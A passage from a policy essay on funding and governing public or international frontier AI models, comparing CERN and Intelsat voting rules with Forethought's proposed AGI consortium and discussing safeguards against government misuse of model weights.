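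It may also be impossible to meet both criteria at once. Moonshot's attempt to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, for example, left most of it in place. If every sufficiently capable model failed the safety test, the government should pay for none of them, but officials who had promised voters an American open model would be tempted to relax the test. Congress could give the decision to an independent body. It could also offer a smaller sum for a model that met the performance criterion but failed the safety test, to be run as a hosted public service with its weights kept private.

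A prize for the first laboratory to finish would create another race and encourage laboratories to skip precautions. The government could avoid this by paying equal amounts to every laboratory that passed by a fixed date, though it would have to budget for several winners.

### Sharing ownership between countries

Few countries can afford to build a frontier model alone. Since at least 2018, European researchers have called for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle-physics laboratory that twelve European states founded in 1954. CERN's members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on the council. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available. In 2025 the European Commission described its gigafactory plan as "akin to a CERN for AI".

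CERN's rules suit a shared research instrument. They would work less well for a frontier model, because member countries would want their companies and armies to use it, and a duty to publish everything would require releasing the model's weights even if they were dangerous. The countries paying the most might also refuse to be outvoted by those paying the least.

Intelsat, the consortium that built the first worldwide satellite network, gave members votes in proportion to their investment. Under its interim agreements of 1964, each country was represented by a designated telecom body. The American member, a private company called Comsat, began with a 61% share and also managed the system. New members could dilute that share, but only to 50.6%. Comsat could therefore block any decision, but it needed another 12.5 percentage points of votes from other members to pass important ones.

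Other members disliked that one American company, Comsat, was both the majority owner and the manager, and that American manufacturers won most of the contracts. The 1964 agreements were designed to be temporary, and the permanent ones took effect in 1973. They based each member's investment share on its use of the system. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board, and a major decision normally needed the support of at least four members with two-thirds of the votes. Governments also got an assembly in which each had one vote, and an international staff took over management from Comsat in stages. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competing satellites and undersea cables had ended its near-monopoly and made an organisation of more than 140 countries look slow.

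Forethought models its proposed international AGI project on Intelsat. The United States would own 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that follow the rules, half divided equally and half by population. Later members could buy the remaining 23%, and companies could invest without getting voting rights.

If every share were voted, the nine founders together would have 67%, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision. The United States could block any such decision. To pass one, it would need the votes of nearly all the other founders, unless later members made up the difference. This arrangement is much closer to Intelsat's in 1964 than in 1973.

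Forethought's arrangement would also be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But Intelsat's smaller members could bargain in 1971 because the United States wanted their traffic and they could threaten to build their own satellites. Members of an AGI project would have agreed not to train rival models without permission. Once the project succeeded, its majority owner might need nothing from the smaller members, so they would do better to get the 1973 rules at the start.

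### Another competitor in the race

In the race model, each extra team can make every team less careful, and a public laboratory at the frontier would be an extra team. A public fallback would not be one if it deliberately stayed behind the frontier. The law could forbid the program from training a model more capable at hacking or biology than the best closed model from a year earlier. Such a model could still translate documents and support research, but it couldn't counter a company that was trying to seize power.

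Supporters of a public laboratory that competes at the frontier can reply that it would have no shareholders and no need to sell anything, so it could stop for safety reasons and share its methods with everyone. That is plausible for a university consortium, but less so for a national project meant to beat China. An international project with exclusive rights would remove the race among its members, but it would create the monopoly that decentralization is meant to prevent.

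### A government's own model

Public ownership can also give a government the power that decentralization was meant to limit. How much power it gives depends mainly on who holds the weights. The Swiss government can't withdraw Apertus from anyone who has downloaded it, and outsiders can search its data and code for signs of a hidden loyalty. But if a frontier model were too dangerous to publish, the state that hosted it could read users' questions, refuse service to opponents and keep a stronger version for itself. The US Energy Department, which is sponsoring Genesis-Science-1, also develops the country's nuclear weapons.

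Some safeguards are ordinary institutional rules. The body that builds the model should not license or test its competitors, because it would have the same conflict of interest AT&T had when it judged other companies' telephones. Its directors could have fixed terms and its budget could cover several years, so that a minister couldn't threaten their jobs or its funding over a single decision. The law could require officials to use the same version of the model as the public and to let auditors inspect records of any internal use.

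Others are technical. Forethought suggests dividing up the encrypted weights and giving the founders shared kill switches. The United States might not accept the kill switches, so Forethought also suggests a milder alternative, in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy its own if it thought the others were breaking the agreement. But half the computing power would be in the United States. If the American government managed to reassemble the weights, it would still have plenty of computing power to run the model even if the other founders destroyed all their chips.
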